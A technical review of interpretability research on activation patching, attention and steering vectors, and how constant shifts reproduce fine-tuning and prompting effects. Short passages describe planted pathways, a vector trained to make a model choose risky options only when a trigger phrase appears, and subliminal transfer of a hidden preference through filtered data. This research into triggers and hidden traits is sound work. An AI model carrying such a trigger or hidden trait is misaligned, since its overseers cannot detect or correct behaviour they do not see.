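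Random noise is a weak control in a space with thousands of dimensions, because most of it falls along directions that hardly affect later layers. Activation differences between unrelated prompts, rescaled to the same size, would be a stronger control. The closest existing result on intervening at the wrong tokens is from Wu and colleagues, who searched for a direction at earlier tokens one at a time and found accuracies near zero at most of them.

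### Does one token's state hold the count?

Looking for a configuration makes sense only if no single token already holds everything the model needs. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (Grant, Goodman and McClelland, 2025) tests whether one does, using a counting task. A network reads 1 to 20 demonstration tokens and a trigger, then has to produce as many response tokens as there were demonstration tokens and stop. It could keep a running count or recount the tokens at every step.

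Recurrent networks pass a single state from step to step, so any running count has to be in that state. In recurrent networks trained with different tokens for demonstration and response, DAS found a variable that rises during the demonstration and falls during the response. For transformers with two layers, Grant and colleagues replaced the latest token's whole hidden state after the first layer with one from another sequence. If that state held a running count, the model should have continued from the other sequence's count, but in 96.4% of trials it behaved as if the state had not been replaced. The same happened in 94.9% of trials in a variant with filler tokens, which break the link between position and count.

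This is expected from the architecture, because a running count has to pass from one token to the next and each attention layer allows only one such step. Two layers therefore cannot carry a count to 20. Grant and colleagues prove this under the assumption that each new count requires the previous one. The experiment confirms the argument but does not show what models with dozens of layers do.

The count can depend on many tokens without being a configuration. In Grant and colleagues' account, attention adds up a contribution from each token, with opposite signs for demonstration and response tokens. They checked this in a one-layer transformer without position information, where adding extra contributions to the sum moved the stopping point as predicted every time. Suppose each demonstration token contributes 1, each response token contributes −1, and attention weighs them equally. After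 D demonstration tokens and R response tokens, the average is (D − R)/(D + R), which is zero exactly when the model should stop. An average can therefore carry the count, and reordering the tokens would not change it.

### Success through a dormant pathway

An intervention can also produce the right answer by a route the model does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a toy network that copies its input x to its output. In Wu and colleagues' version, which differs only in a sign, the three hidden values are (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second value plus the third. The output therefore normally comes from the third value alone. The first value is "disconnected" because it varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second is "dormant" because it could affect the output but is always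 zero.

Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the disconnected and dormant values, changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1) and the output from 1 to 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The output changes because the patch uses the variation in the disconnected value to activate the dormant one. The third value is still 1, even though the patch appears to have found where the network stores x.

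To look for this in GPT-2, Makelov and colleagues used the same name task as Wu and colleagues. They ran DAS on the hidden units of layer 8's feed-forward network, which earlier work had not found to matter for the task, and on the last token's hidden state after that layer. They measured the percentage by which each patch reduced the right name's logit lead over the wrong name. At 100% the two logits are equal, and at 200% the wrong name leads by as much as the right name did before.

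| What they patched | Reduction in lead | Answers reversed |
|---|---|---|
| One direction in the feed-forward units | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All feed-forward units | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in the hidden state | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole hidden state | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Most of the first direction's effect depended on a part that cannot influence the output by itself, and replacing all the units did not help. The direction in the hidden state passed both tests. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend patching hidden states, through which all the information at a token must pass, and checking more than the final answer.

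Wu and colleagues reply that the test for illusions can reject a good direction. In the toy network, the third value alone, (0, 0, 1), is the right direction. Removing its disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this vector gives an output of only 1.8 instead of 5. But this calculation doesn't rescale the shortened vector to length 1, as the patching formula requires. With rescaling, the output is the full 5. The illusory direction also gives 5 after rescaling, so the test cannot distinguish the two directions in this toy network. GPT-2's feed-forward layers have hundreds of directions that affect the output, so the test can still distinguish directions there.

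Their other objections are stronger. Reversing 4.2% of the answers looks more like a failure to find anything than a convincing illusion. In a second experiment, on facts recalled by a larger GPT-2 model, Makelov and colleagues found illusory directions that did reverse answers. But they fitted and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts, so it may only mean "give the source's answer" and would probably not work for other facts. Wu and colleagues also reject the word "illusion", since real hidden states vary along disconnected directions too, but this does not explain why patching one direction moved the answer while patching all the units did not.

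Later work suggests that DAS will use dormant pathways when they are available. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) drew attention to interventions that push hidden states outside their natural range. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) then planted pathways in four language models that were inactive on every test prompt but could respond to an intervention. They trained DAS on these models to switch "he" and "she". For three of the four kinds of pathway, the planted pathways supplied most of the decision in 81–100% of DAS's successes. These interventions acted on hidden states, so Makelov and colleagues' advice does not remove the risk. Checking whether a patched state resembled natural ones did not help either, because on this task the patched states that succeeded through planted pathways were closer to natural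 states than those that succeeded in the normal way.

Planted pathways do not show how common natural ones are. In unmodified models, Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8% of the successes of standard interventions, including DAS, depended on later units leaving their usual range. Their check caught 80–94% of planted cases of this kind, but at most 2.6% of planted cases in which each unit stayed within its usual range and only the combination was unusual. Each of their interventions changed a single token. Changing many tokens at once creates more opportunities for unusual combinations, including between tokens.

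### Flexible maps can fit almost any algorithm

DAS uses a rotation, so it assumes that a variable occupies a linear subspace. A more flexible map might find variables stored in other ways, but it can also fit algorithms that the model does not use. Grant and colleagues saw a mild form of this in recurrent networks that used the same token for demonstration and response. Rotations fitted poorly, but when they allowed any invertible linear map, accuracy rose above 95% for two different algorithms. One counts up and then down, and the other keeps two separate counts.

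Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it, if the map between them is unrestricted. The proof assumes that there are countably many possible inputs, that different inputs give different hidden states at every layer, and that each output can be produced by some hidden state at every layer. The algorithm's steps must also fit the order of the network's layers.

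The argument is roughly that each hidden state identifies its input, so the map can compute the algorithm's variable from the input and store it in a separate coordinate. After the swap, the inverse map can return a hidden state that makes the network produce the required answer, so the network itself doesn't have to carry out the algorithm.

Such maps can also be learned in practice. Sutter and colleagues trained nonlinear maps on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters, using the task of supplying the right name. The maps reached 100% accuracy even on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. As the 410-million-parameter model trained, the accuracy of linear maps followed its real performance more closely than the accuracy of nonlinear maps did. However, Geiger and colleagues found that DAS, which uses linear maps, could also raise accuracy above chance in a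 random network if the network's hidden layer was far larger than its input.

The nonlinear maps failed on test sentences with names that had not appeared in training. Sutter and colleagues conclude that generalization should be central to such analyses. Generalization matters even more for searches across several tokens, because the number of free values in a full rotation grows with the square of the number of tokens.

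## What can attention read from a shift that all tokens share?

Because tokens affect one another only through attention, the attention formula limits what a mean shift can do. For each token, an attention head (one of several attention units in a layer) multiplies the hidden state by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update token i, it takes the dot product of the query qᵢ with the key kⱼ of every token j up to and including i. These products are the scores. (Models also divide them by a constant, left out here.) The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

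aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ · kₗ).

The head's output for token i is the weighted sum of the values, Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ. If every hidden state moves by the same vector m, every query moves by a fixed vector m_q, every key by m_k and every value by m_v. This ignores normalization, which alters these shifts somewhat.

### Keys and values

Adding m_k to every key changes the score of token j from qᵢ · kⱼ to qᵢ · kⱼ + qᵢ · m_k. The extra term is the same for every j, so it multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by the same factor and cancels. Scores of 2 and 0 give weights of 0.88 and 0.12, and so do scores of 5 and 3.

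Adding m_v to every value changes the output to Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ + m_v, because the weights sum to one. Every token therefore receives m_v in full, regardless of where it attends. This lets a shared shift carry information that applies to a whole text, such as its language. But shifting all the keys equally cannot direct attention to a particular token, because that requires differences between keys.

The part of this argument about keys comes from *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür, 2023), which proved that key biases are redundant. A bias is a constant vector that a trained model adds to every query, key or value. *Multi-Head Attention* (2020) had already made the same point. Namazifar and colleagues also tested it on RoBERTa-large, a language model trained to classify the sentiment of sentences. Replacing all its key biases with random numbers between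 −5 and 5 left accuracy at 96.4%. Random query biases lowered it to 70.1%, and random value biases to 49.1%, which is about chance.

*SageBwd* (2026) used this cancellation to subtract the mean key from every key before rounding the keys to low precision, and found the subtraction critical for stable training. The cancellation depends on softmax, however. *Linearizing Vision Transformer with Test-Time Training* (2026) replaced softmax attention with a layer that needs less compute but doesn't cancel shared shifts, so it had to center the keys explicitly to keep those shifts from affecting the output.

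### Queries

The shift also changes the queries. The new score is (qᵢ + m_q) · (kⱼ + m_k), which expands into four terms:

| Term | Varies with the reading token i | Varies with the token read, j | Effect on the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| qᵢ · kⱼ | yes | yes | gives the original weights |
| qᵢ · m_k | yes | no | none |
| m_q · kⱼ | no | yes | can change them |
| m_q · m_k | no | no | none |

*Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) derives this for a vector added after normalization. The third term changes the weight of one token relative to another only if m_q · (kⱼ − kₗ) is not zero, so it depends on differences that already exist between the keys. It also favors the same tokens for every query.

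In the earlier YES/NO grid, each YES has key (1, 0) and each NO has key (0, 1). If a later token's scores for all four markers are equal, adding (2, 0) to its query raises the attention weight of each YES from 0.25 to 0.44 and lowers that of each NO to 0.06. The shift cannot favor one YES over the other because both have the same key.

This term can have large effects. Luo and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by adding difference-of-means vectors to the queries in every layer. Without steering, fewer than 30 of about 250 tokens received 80% of a head's attention. Steering often moved attention away from these tokens, and accuracy on school math problems fell from 75.2% to 22.5%. In one case, the steered model's output described the price of a pizza as missing, although the prompt stated it. Luo and colleagues then removed the parts of the vectors that act on key differences between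 the heavily attended tokens and the rest, in the 20% of heads where these parts were largest. Accuracy recovered to 66.6%, and steering kept over 95% of its strength.

These vectors went into the queries alone, so they could act only by changing attention weights. A vector added to the hidden states can also act through the values and the feed-forward networks. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, measured how much each route matters when the same refusal vector is added at every token, in three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. At each step they ran the model without the vector, saved its attention weights, and reused them in the steered run. Steering lost only 8.8% of its effect on average. When they held the values at their unsteered levels instead, it lost 64%. Removing the vector from the inputs of the feed-forward networks cost 45%. (The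 routes overlap, so the losses don't have to add up to 100%.)

This agrees with the derivation, but refusal applies to a request as a whole, so the model may not need to find particular tokens. Steering a behavior that requires finding particular tokens could depend more on the weights.

### Distance

The models that Namazifar and colleagues tested add position information to the hidden states at the input. Most current language models instead use rotary position encoding, which splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. With this encoding, the contribution of m_k to a score depends on the distance between the two tokens, so it no longer cancels, but it still does not depend on the content of the token being read.

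The fastest pair usually turns by one radian per token. If the query is (2, 0) in this pair and the key shift is (1, 0), the shift adds 2 cos Δ to the score of a token Δ positions back. This is 2 for the reading token itself and −1.98 for the token three positions back. With a common setting and 128 numbers per key, the slowest pair turns by only 0.12 radians in 1,000 tokens. In that pair, the same query and shift add 2 at distance zero and 1.99 at distance 1,000, so the shift almost cancels.

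In principle, a shift that all tokens share can make attention favor any distance. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) proved that for any nonzero query and any distance, there is a key such that, if all tokens have that key, attention peaks at that distance.

Trained models seem to use this shared shift. *TriAttention* (2026) measured queries and keys before rotation and found that they cluster tightly around fixed centers away from zero. In about 90% of the heads of Qwen3-8B, the length of the average vector was more than 95% of the average length of the vectors. Scores computed from only the average query and average key vary with distance, and their correlation with the real scores averaged above 0.5 across the heads of three models. The shared part of the keys thus predicts a good deal of how attention varies with distance, but this evidence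 is correlational, since *TriAttention* did not test whether changing the centers changes attention.

A preference for some distances can help a model read a configuration. The crosswise and straight grids contain the same four toy states, so without position information a later token gets the same attention output from both. If a shift makes that token attend mostly to the position of the first marker, the output will be close to a YES for one grid and a NO for the other, because the grids have different markers at that position.

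### A shift for some of the tokens

Suppose only some tokens receive the key shift, and it raises each of their scores by c for a given query. The shift then multiplies the odds of attending to this group rather than to the rest by exp(c), but leaves the ratios of weights within the group unchanged. With c = 2, a group that had 20% of the attention would get 65%. The shift therefore distinguishes the group from other tokens, but not its members from one another.

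Adding a steering vector to only some tokens, such as those of the answer, can change how attention is divided between them and the rest of the text. Adding the same vector to every token could not do this through the keys. This limit is consistent with Kobrosly's finding that patching only the centroid of the YES/NO markers fails to restore the model's answer. Giving different groups of tokens different shifts is more powerful, and could let a model look up which items belong together.

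The first token of a text is a natural example of a token left out of a shift. In *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs*, Wertheimer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the keys in Llama3, Gemma and OLMo models share a large offset. Queries tend to point away from this offset, so most scores are negative before rotation. The first token's key is unusually short and lies close to zero, so its scores are also near zero. Because these scores are higher than most, the first token receives much of the attention. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that its value vector is also small, so attending to it adds little to the output. If the offset were added to the first token's key as well, its score advantage would largely disappear.

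### Normalization

Current models normalize each hidden state before attention reads it. One common version, RMSNorm, divides the state by the root mean square of its entries, which gives all states the same length, and then multiplies each entry by a learned weight. The main alternative, LayerNorm, first subtracts the average of the state's entries (Ferrando et al.). That average is taken within a single state, so subtracting it doesn't remove the centroid of the tokens.

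When all tokens share a large shift, normalization shrinks the differences between them. For example, the hidden states (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) both have length 1 and are 1.41 apart. Adding (0, 0, 3) to both and rescaling them to length 1 gives (0.32, 0, 0.95) and (0, 0.32, 0.95), which are 0.45 apart. If these states are the keys and the query is (2, 0, 0), the shift changes the scores from 2 and 0 to 0.63 and 0, and the attention weights from 0.88 and 0.12 to 0.65 and 0.35. If the reading token receives the same shift, its query changes too, and the weights become 0.55 and 0.45. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) describes the general rule that multiplying all scores by a factor below one spreads attention more evenly.

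Normalization also divides each token's state by its own divisor, so a shared shift is no longer exactly the same for every token. Cheng and colleagues include this scaling in their derivation. If the second state were (0, 3, 0), it would become (0, 0.71, 0.71) after the shift, while the first would still be (0.32, 0, 0.95). Their third entries differ, and a query that reads that entry would favor the token whose hidden state was shorter. So the cancellation in the keys is exact for a vector added after normalization, but only approximate for steering, which usually adds the vector before normalization.

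### Angle and length

Adding a vector to a hidden state changes both its direction and its length. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) separated the two effects in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Their steering directions were differences of means for truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment, with two datasets for sentiment.

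Probes trained on the hidden states did about as well as probes trained on the same states rescaled to length 1, while probes trained on the lengths alone stayed near chance. So for the properties tested, the readable information is in the direction of a hidden state.

To steer by angle, they fixed γ, the cosine of the angle between the steered state and the steering direction s. If r is the state's original length and p is the unit vector along its part perpendicular to s, the steered state is

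y = βr(γs + √(1 − γ²) p).

With β = 1 this is a pure rotation, and other values of β change only the length. Adding just enough of s to reach the same γ gives the same direction but usually a longer state. If the original state was perpendicular to s, its length grows by a factor of 1/√(1 − γ²), which is 1.05 for γ = 0.3 and 1.40 for γ = 0.7.

At γ = 0.7, pure rotation raised perplexity much more than the additive version did, and it also reduced accuracy on general knowledge questions more. Making the rotated states 20% longer reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8, while the measures of the steered property changed by no more than about 2.5 percentage points. The best length is uncertain, because 20% was the largest increase tested.

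Length matters even though normalization removes it before attention reads the states. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer state has more room for information besides the steered property, but they did not test this. A more specific explanation may be that length controls how far later layers can turn a steered state, which could help or hurt. If all states become 20% longer, the next attention layer reads the same normalized states and produces the same output, but adding that output to the longer states changes their direction less. This effect follows from the formulas, but whether it explains the lower perplexity is untested.

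In another comparison, however, adding the same vector to every token gave very similar results whether or not each state's original length was then restored. Length made a large difference only when every token had to reach the same angle γ. That requirement also removes the differences between the tokens' normalized states along s, so part of the damage from strong rotation may come from losing those differences.

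## How much of what fine-tuning and prompting change is a constant shift?

Fine-tuning changes a trained model's weights by training it further on a smaller set of examples. Both fine-tuning and changing the prompt can move the hidden states of different tokens by different amounts and in different directions. Yet in several experiments, one fixed vector reproduced much of the effect. "Fixed" can mean the same for every token in a prompt, which makes the vector a mean shift, or the same for every prompt at one particular token. Most of these experiments establish that the vector is fixed in only one of these senses.

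### Traces in unrelated text

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) looked for fixed shifts in 33 narrowly fine-tuned models. Twenty had learned false facts, for example about baking cakes, from synthetic documents. Six had learned to give harmful advice, six to play a word-guessing game, and one to express a love of cats.

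Each fine-tuned model and its original processed 10,000 samples of ordinary text, unrelated to the fine-tuning. Subtracting the original's middle-layer hidden state from the fine-tuned model's at each of the first five token positions, then averaging over the samples, gives a separate vector for each position.

The vectors revealed the subject of the training. Minder and colleagues inserted a vector into a short prompt that makes the model repeat a word, then looked at which words it produced. At the best position, 20–80% of the top 20 tokens were related to the training. They gave these lists and samples of steered text to an agent built on GPT-5, which could also ask both models five questions. The agent identified the general subject for 91% of the fine-tuned models, compared with 39% for an agent that had 50 questions but no access to the vectors.

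The steered text came from adding a vector to the fine-tuned model, which already contains the change made by fine-tuning. The text shows that the vector moves output toward the subject of the training data, but not that adding the vector to the original model would reproduce the effects of fine-tuning.

In a second test, Minder and colleagues replaced the fine-tuned model's component along a vector with the original model's, at every token. This made predictions on the training documents worse in all three models tested, and improved predictions on ordinary text in two of them. As a control, they used differences between hidden states at randomly chosen tokens, which mostly had little effect.

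They suspect that the shift is a form of overfitting. If every training document concerns the same subject, the model can reduce its training loss by representing that subject all the time. The results of mixing ordinary text into the training data support this. Adding 4,000 ordinary samples to 40,000 training documents weakened the traces considerably, and with 40,000 ordinary samples the agents no longer identified the subject on average. With that larger amount, one of the three models also learned the false facts less well, but the other two lost much less. A model can therefore learn much of the same material with a far weaker constant shift. Broad training of the kind that turns a model into a chat assistant left little or no trace.

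### One line, or one vector?

An average can be computed however much the individual shifts differ, so these results do not show that the shifts are alike. Wang, Engels and colleagues compared individual shifts directly in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025). They studied models that apply their fine-tuning in situations unlike the training examples. For instance, a model trained on distances between "City 12345" and other cities may be able to say that City 12345 is Tokyo, and a model trained to choose risky options may describe itself as a risk-taker.

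Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the weights and learns a low-rank addition to them. In the main experiments, the addition had rank 64 and affected only one matrix in one layer, so the shifts could spread over 64 directions. They measured the shifts at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Almost all pairs of these 40 shifts had a cosine similarity with an absolute value close to 1.

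This means the shifts lie along one line, which is a weaker finding than all of them being the same vector. The absolute value of cosine similarity ignores length and sign, so two tokens that moved by 3v and −v would count as perfectly aligned. Their mean shift would be v, and 80% of the squared size of the change would be in the configuration.

Adding a single vector at a fixed strength is a better test. For a model trained on outputs of the unnamed function 3x + 2, vectors extracted from the LoRA reproduced the ability to describe the function when added in early layers, though less reliably than the LoRA did. Vectors that Wang and colleagues trained from scratch matched or outperformed LoRA on the city, function and risk tasks.

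But they added the trained vectors only at the codename's tokens in the city and function tasks, and only at the last token in the risk task. These vectors are constant across prompts but not across tokens, so in a long prompt they mostly change the configuration.

The trained vectors were not unique either. For a codename such as "City 12345", subtracting its average hidden state from that of the real name, "London", gives a vector that also worked well in early layers. The trained vectors had very low cosine similarity with this vector, and low similarity with one another when training started from different random values. A constant vector that works is therefore not necessarily the one that fine-tuning produced.

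Wang and colleagues also found that adding a constant vector can produce conditional behavior. They trained a vector to make the model choose risky options when a trigger phrase was present and safe ones otherwise. They added the vector to the last token whether or not the trigger was present, and the model still chose correctly on nearly all new examples. They propose that the vector changes the last token's query so that it attends to the trigger if there is one. Supporting this, the trigger stopped working when they restored the original queries at that token in all layers. Luo and colleagues found this effect on queries harmful in math problems, but here training made it useful. However, neither the vector nor LoRA made the model report that it had a trigger, which was the out-of-context part of the task.

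### A shift passed from teacher to student

Fine-tuning can also create a constant shift whose meaning never visibly appears in the training data. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) told a teacher model that it loved cats, had it write number sequences, and filtered out any that hinted at cats. They then fine-tuned a student, a copy of the same model, on 10,000 sequences. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share of answers naming the cat as favorite animal rose from 2% to 68%.

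The teacher vector is the average change in the hidden state when the cat instruction replaces a neutral one. The student vector is the average change due to fine-tuning, with the neutral instruction used both before and after. Blank and colleagues measured both vectors at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The cosine similarity between the two vectors rose steadily during training, but it stayed at about 0.1 for students trained on numbers from a neutral teacher.

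When the teacher vector was removed from the teacher as it wrote the numbers, with the cat instruction still in place, students trained on those numbers acquired almost none of the preference. Steering a model with the teacher vector, without the instruction, produced numbers that passed the preference on.

The results for the student vector were less complete. Replacing the student's component along this vector with the original model's removed more than half of the preference. Adding the vector to the original model created a preference without any training, but it was weaker than the one fine-tuning produced. For Qwen, this meant adding the layer 10 vector to every prompt token at every layer, a much larger intervention than a single mean shift at layer 10.

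The teacher vector also helps predict which preferences will transfer. Across 16 animals, the success of steering with it correlated at 0.75 with the preference students acquired, and preferences for the four animals for which steering never worked did not transfer at all. When Blank and colleagues steered teachers with random vectors, the students learned these vectors too, so alignment with the teacher does not by itself imply a recognizable change in behavior.

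All of these students were trained with LoRA, at rank 8 in the main experiments. When Blank and colleagues trained all the weights instead, the preference did not transfer in any of three models, and students of steered teachers learned the steering vector less consistently. Wang and colleagues' evidence also comes from models trained with LoRA. A constant shift may therefore be more typical of low-rank training than of fine-tuning in general.

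### Averaged and fitted constants

How much of a model's change a constant shift can reproduce depends heavily on how researchers choose the shift. Meral and colleagues compared two choices of shift in image and video models after reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce outputs that earn a higher score. These models start from noise and remove it in steps, and at each step they predict a direction of change called the velocity.

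The averaged vectors are the mean difference in activations between the tuned and original models, taken over tokens, prompts and steps. The fitted vectors are trained by gradient descent to make the original model's velocity predictions match the tuned model's as closely as possible. Neither method uses the score. Both add one vector per layer to every token of the same type. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, image and text tokens get separate vectors, which contain 0.29 million numbers in total, compared with 18.8 million in the LoRA they replace. The table gives the share of the tuned model's improvement that each kind of vector recovered.

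| Model | What the score measures | Averaged | Fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | human preference | 61.0% | 90.8% |
| The same, trained with no penalty for drifting from the original | human preference | 70.8% | 95.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | legible text | 21.5% | 94.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | the requested objects and composition | 12.2% | 95.9% |
| FLUX.1 | human preference | 64.7% | 90.0% |
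| FLUX.1 | human preference, another scorer | 79.0% | 96.3% |
| Wan2.1 (video) | human preference | 59.3% | 111.9% |
| Wan2.2 (video) | rule-based tasks | 60.8% | 89.8% |

For human preference in Stable Diffusion, the averaged vectors had nearly the right direction but were too short. Rescaling them to the length of the fitted vectors raised the gain from 0.95 to 1.23 points, compared with 1.42 for the fitted vectors themselves. For legible text, the averaged vectors pointed in the wrong direction. When Meral and colleagues removed the part of the fitted vectors that lay along the averaged ones, the remainder kept 96% of the gain.

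The part of a fitted vector that matters can be small. In a shorter run that started from the averaged vectors, the fitted vectors ended with a cosine similarity of 0.97 to those averages, so only about 6% of their squared length was perpendicular to them. Yet they produced about as much gain as vectors fitted from zero. The two sets of fitted vectors had a cosine similarity of only 0.33 with each other, so here too, different constants had nearly the same effect.

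One reason for the gap is that averaging minimizes the squared error in the shifts themselves, whereas fitting minimizes the error in the output. Suppose that two inputs should shift by 0 and 2 along some direction, and that the output is three times as sensitive to an error in the second. The average shift is 1, but the constant s that minimizes the squared output error, s² + 9(2 − s)², is 1.8. When later layers respond differently to different inputs, a plain average gives too little weight to the inputs where errors affect the output most.

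Another constant can therefore work where a difference of means fails, but it may not be what the tuned model uses. For legible text, the fitted vectors recovered 94% of the improvement but closed only 69% of the gap between the two models' velocity predictions. Fitted vectors should also have some success with any weight change. When Meral and colleagues fitted vectors to random changes of about the same size as the trained ones, the vectors reduced the fitting error by 33–44%, compared with 69–87% for the trained changes.

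They also ran reinforcement learning with only the vectors trainable. For human preference and legible text, the vectors exceeded the original gains by about 4%. This shows that a constant shift is enough to reach these scores, regardless of what else ordinary training changes.

### How a constant helps with different prompts

The vectors contain no information about the words a user wants in an image, so the original model must supply it. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, image tokens attend to text tokens and to one another, so shifting only the text tokens can change both how much attention they receive and what information the image tokens get from them. When Meral and colleagues made the image tokens use the original model's text keys and values, only 20.5% of the vectors' gain in legible text remained. The model tuned by reinforcement learning kept 26.4% of its gain under the same intervention,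 which suggests that both gains depend on the same route from text tokens to image tokens.

Text and image tokens receive different vectors, so the change moves the two groups relative to each other as well as shifting the overall mean. In Wan2.1, by contrast, video tokens attend to the text in a separate step that contains only text tokens. Adding a constant to the input of the keys in that step recovered none of the gain, which is close to what the attention formula predicts for a shift that all the keys share.

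A constant shift only partly reproduced the effect of teaching a model something new. Meral and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to teach FLUX.1 the faces of six fictional people. Fitted vectors recovered 68–83% of the improvement in likeness, while a LoRA with the same number of parameters recovered 81–91%. The vectors captured a person's general appearance but missed finer details. After reinforcement learning, however, a LoRA of this size had no detectable advantage over the vectors.

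### What a weight change can do that steering cannot

A simple case shows why updating weights and steering activations are not interchangeable. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, considered a layer that outputs x + F(x), where x is the input carried by the skip connection and F(x) is what the layer computes. Changing the layer's output weights can rescale F(x) without changing x. Steering after the layer acts on the sum, so it cannot adjust x and F(x) separately.

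Suppose a layer outputs x + F(x), where F(x) is x for positive inputs and 0 otherwise. It outputs 2 for an input of 1 and −1 for an input of −1. Doubling F(x) changes the first output to 3 and leaves the second at −1, so the outputs are now 4 apart. Adding a constant to both original outputs keeps them 3 apart, so no constant can reproduce the weight change. Rescaling F(x) can't reproduce a nonzero constant shift either, because F(−1) is 0 and the output for −1 stays the same.

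Adila and colleagues use "steering" more broadly than most, including adjustments that depend on the hidden state. Even a linear adjustment of this kind, which multiplies the sum by a learned factor, cannot change one of these outputs without changing the other. This argument applies to a single layer with fixed F, and later layers may partly make up for the difference.

In their experiments, they trained one constant vector per layer on six language tasks, including common-sense questions and math problems. Average accuracy was 1.7 to 4.7 percentage points below full fine-tuning in four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Steering that depended on the hidden state, with a rank of 8, came within 0.2 to 0.9 points. (These are differences in accuracy, so they are not comparable with the shares of improvement in the image models.)

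The gap was widest on ListOps, a task with nested operations on lists of digits. Qwen 3 4B reached 77.1% with full fine-tuning, 74.0% with the rank-8 version and 65.3% with constants. A rank-1 version, in which tokens move along one line by different amounts, reached 63.6%, so varying the amount did not help on this task without more directions.

### Prompting as a map between clouds

A constant shift can also partly reproduce the effect of a prompt. Blank and colleagues measured how well the original model predicted the cat-loving teacher's number sequences. Adding the teacher vector in every layer, at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, gave 32% of the improvement that came from putting the cat instruction in the prompt.

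*Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, by Cheng and Kriegeskorte, examines how a new instruction changes a model's hidden states. One of its datasets has 1,920 short stories that vary in topic and emotion. The model read each story once with the question "What topic is this text about?" and once with "What emotion does this text express?", and Cheng and Kriegeskorte recorded the hidden state at the final token of each prompt. Each question gave a cloud of points, one per story, and they looked for a single map that turns the first cloud into the second.

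They fitted five kinds of map, each of which includes the ones before it as special cases:

| Map | Formula | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | x + b | moves the whole cloud |
| Rotation with uniform scaling | b + c(x − a)Q | turns or mirrors the cloud and changes its size |
| Axis scaling | b + (x − a)QD | stretches each coordinate separately after the rotation |
| Affine | b + (x − a)M | mixes coordinates in any linear way |
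| Nonlinear | b + g(x − a) | bends the cloud |

Here x is a row vector, Q is a rotation or reflection, D is a diagonal matrix, M is any matrix, and g is a small neural network. The best b for translation is the difference between the two clouds' means, which is the usual steering vector.

Each map was scored on inputs that had not been used to fit it. If E₀ is the summed squared distance between matching points of the two clouds, and E is the same sum after the map is applied, the explained share is (E₀ − E)/E₀. Each map's score counts only the share it explains beyond the map before it. The score for translation therefore uses the earlier split of a change into a shared part and remainders, with stories in place of tokens.

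A translation can explain most of the change and still leave the stories grouped in the wrong way. Suppose that topic and emotion each have two values and that all combinations are equally common. When the prompt asks about topic, a story's topic coordinate is 3 or −3 and its emotion coordinate is 1 or −1. When the prompt asks about emotion, the sizes are reversed, and every story also moves by 6 along a third coordinate. The squared change per story is 2² + 2² + 6² = 44, of which translation explains 36, or 82%. But translation alone leaves stories that differ only in emotion 2 apart and stories that differ only in topic 6 apart, when those distances should be 6 and 2 for the emotion question.

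Translation does not change which stories are closest, because (x + b) − (y + b) = x − y. Rotation with uniform scaling doesn't either, because it multiplies every distance by the same factor. In the example, axis scaling completes the change. But if the topic and emotion directions were tilted by 45 degrees from the first two coordinates, axis scaling would do no better than uniform scaling. The change would then require rotating, stretching and rotating back, which only the affine map allows.

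In the real models, translation explained the largest share of the change, especially in early layers. The affine map added the next most, followed by rotation with uniform scaling, while axis scaling and the nonlinear map added least. The order was different for the distances between inputs. Axis scaling brought them somewhat closer to the pattern the new question requires, and the affine map was the first to recover it almost fully. Cheng and Kriegeskorte take this as evidence that prompts mix features. But the tilted example suggests that a prompt may only strengthen some features and weaken others, along directions that do not line up with the coordinate axes.

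The constant shift also depended on the text. In Llama 3 8B, a shift fitted on the emotional stories explained much less in the deeper layers when applied to passages in different writing styles. Rewording the question made little difference in that model, except in the earliest layers.

### Does the mapped state change the answer?

To test causality, Cheng and Kriegeskorte ran a model on the first question, replaced the final token's hidden state at one layer with its mapped version, and let the model continue. Translation alone moved many answers toward the second question. Each more flexible map brought the answers closer to those produced by inserting the second prompt's real hidden state.

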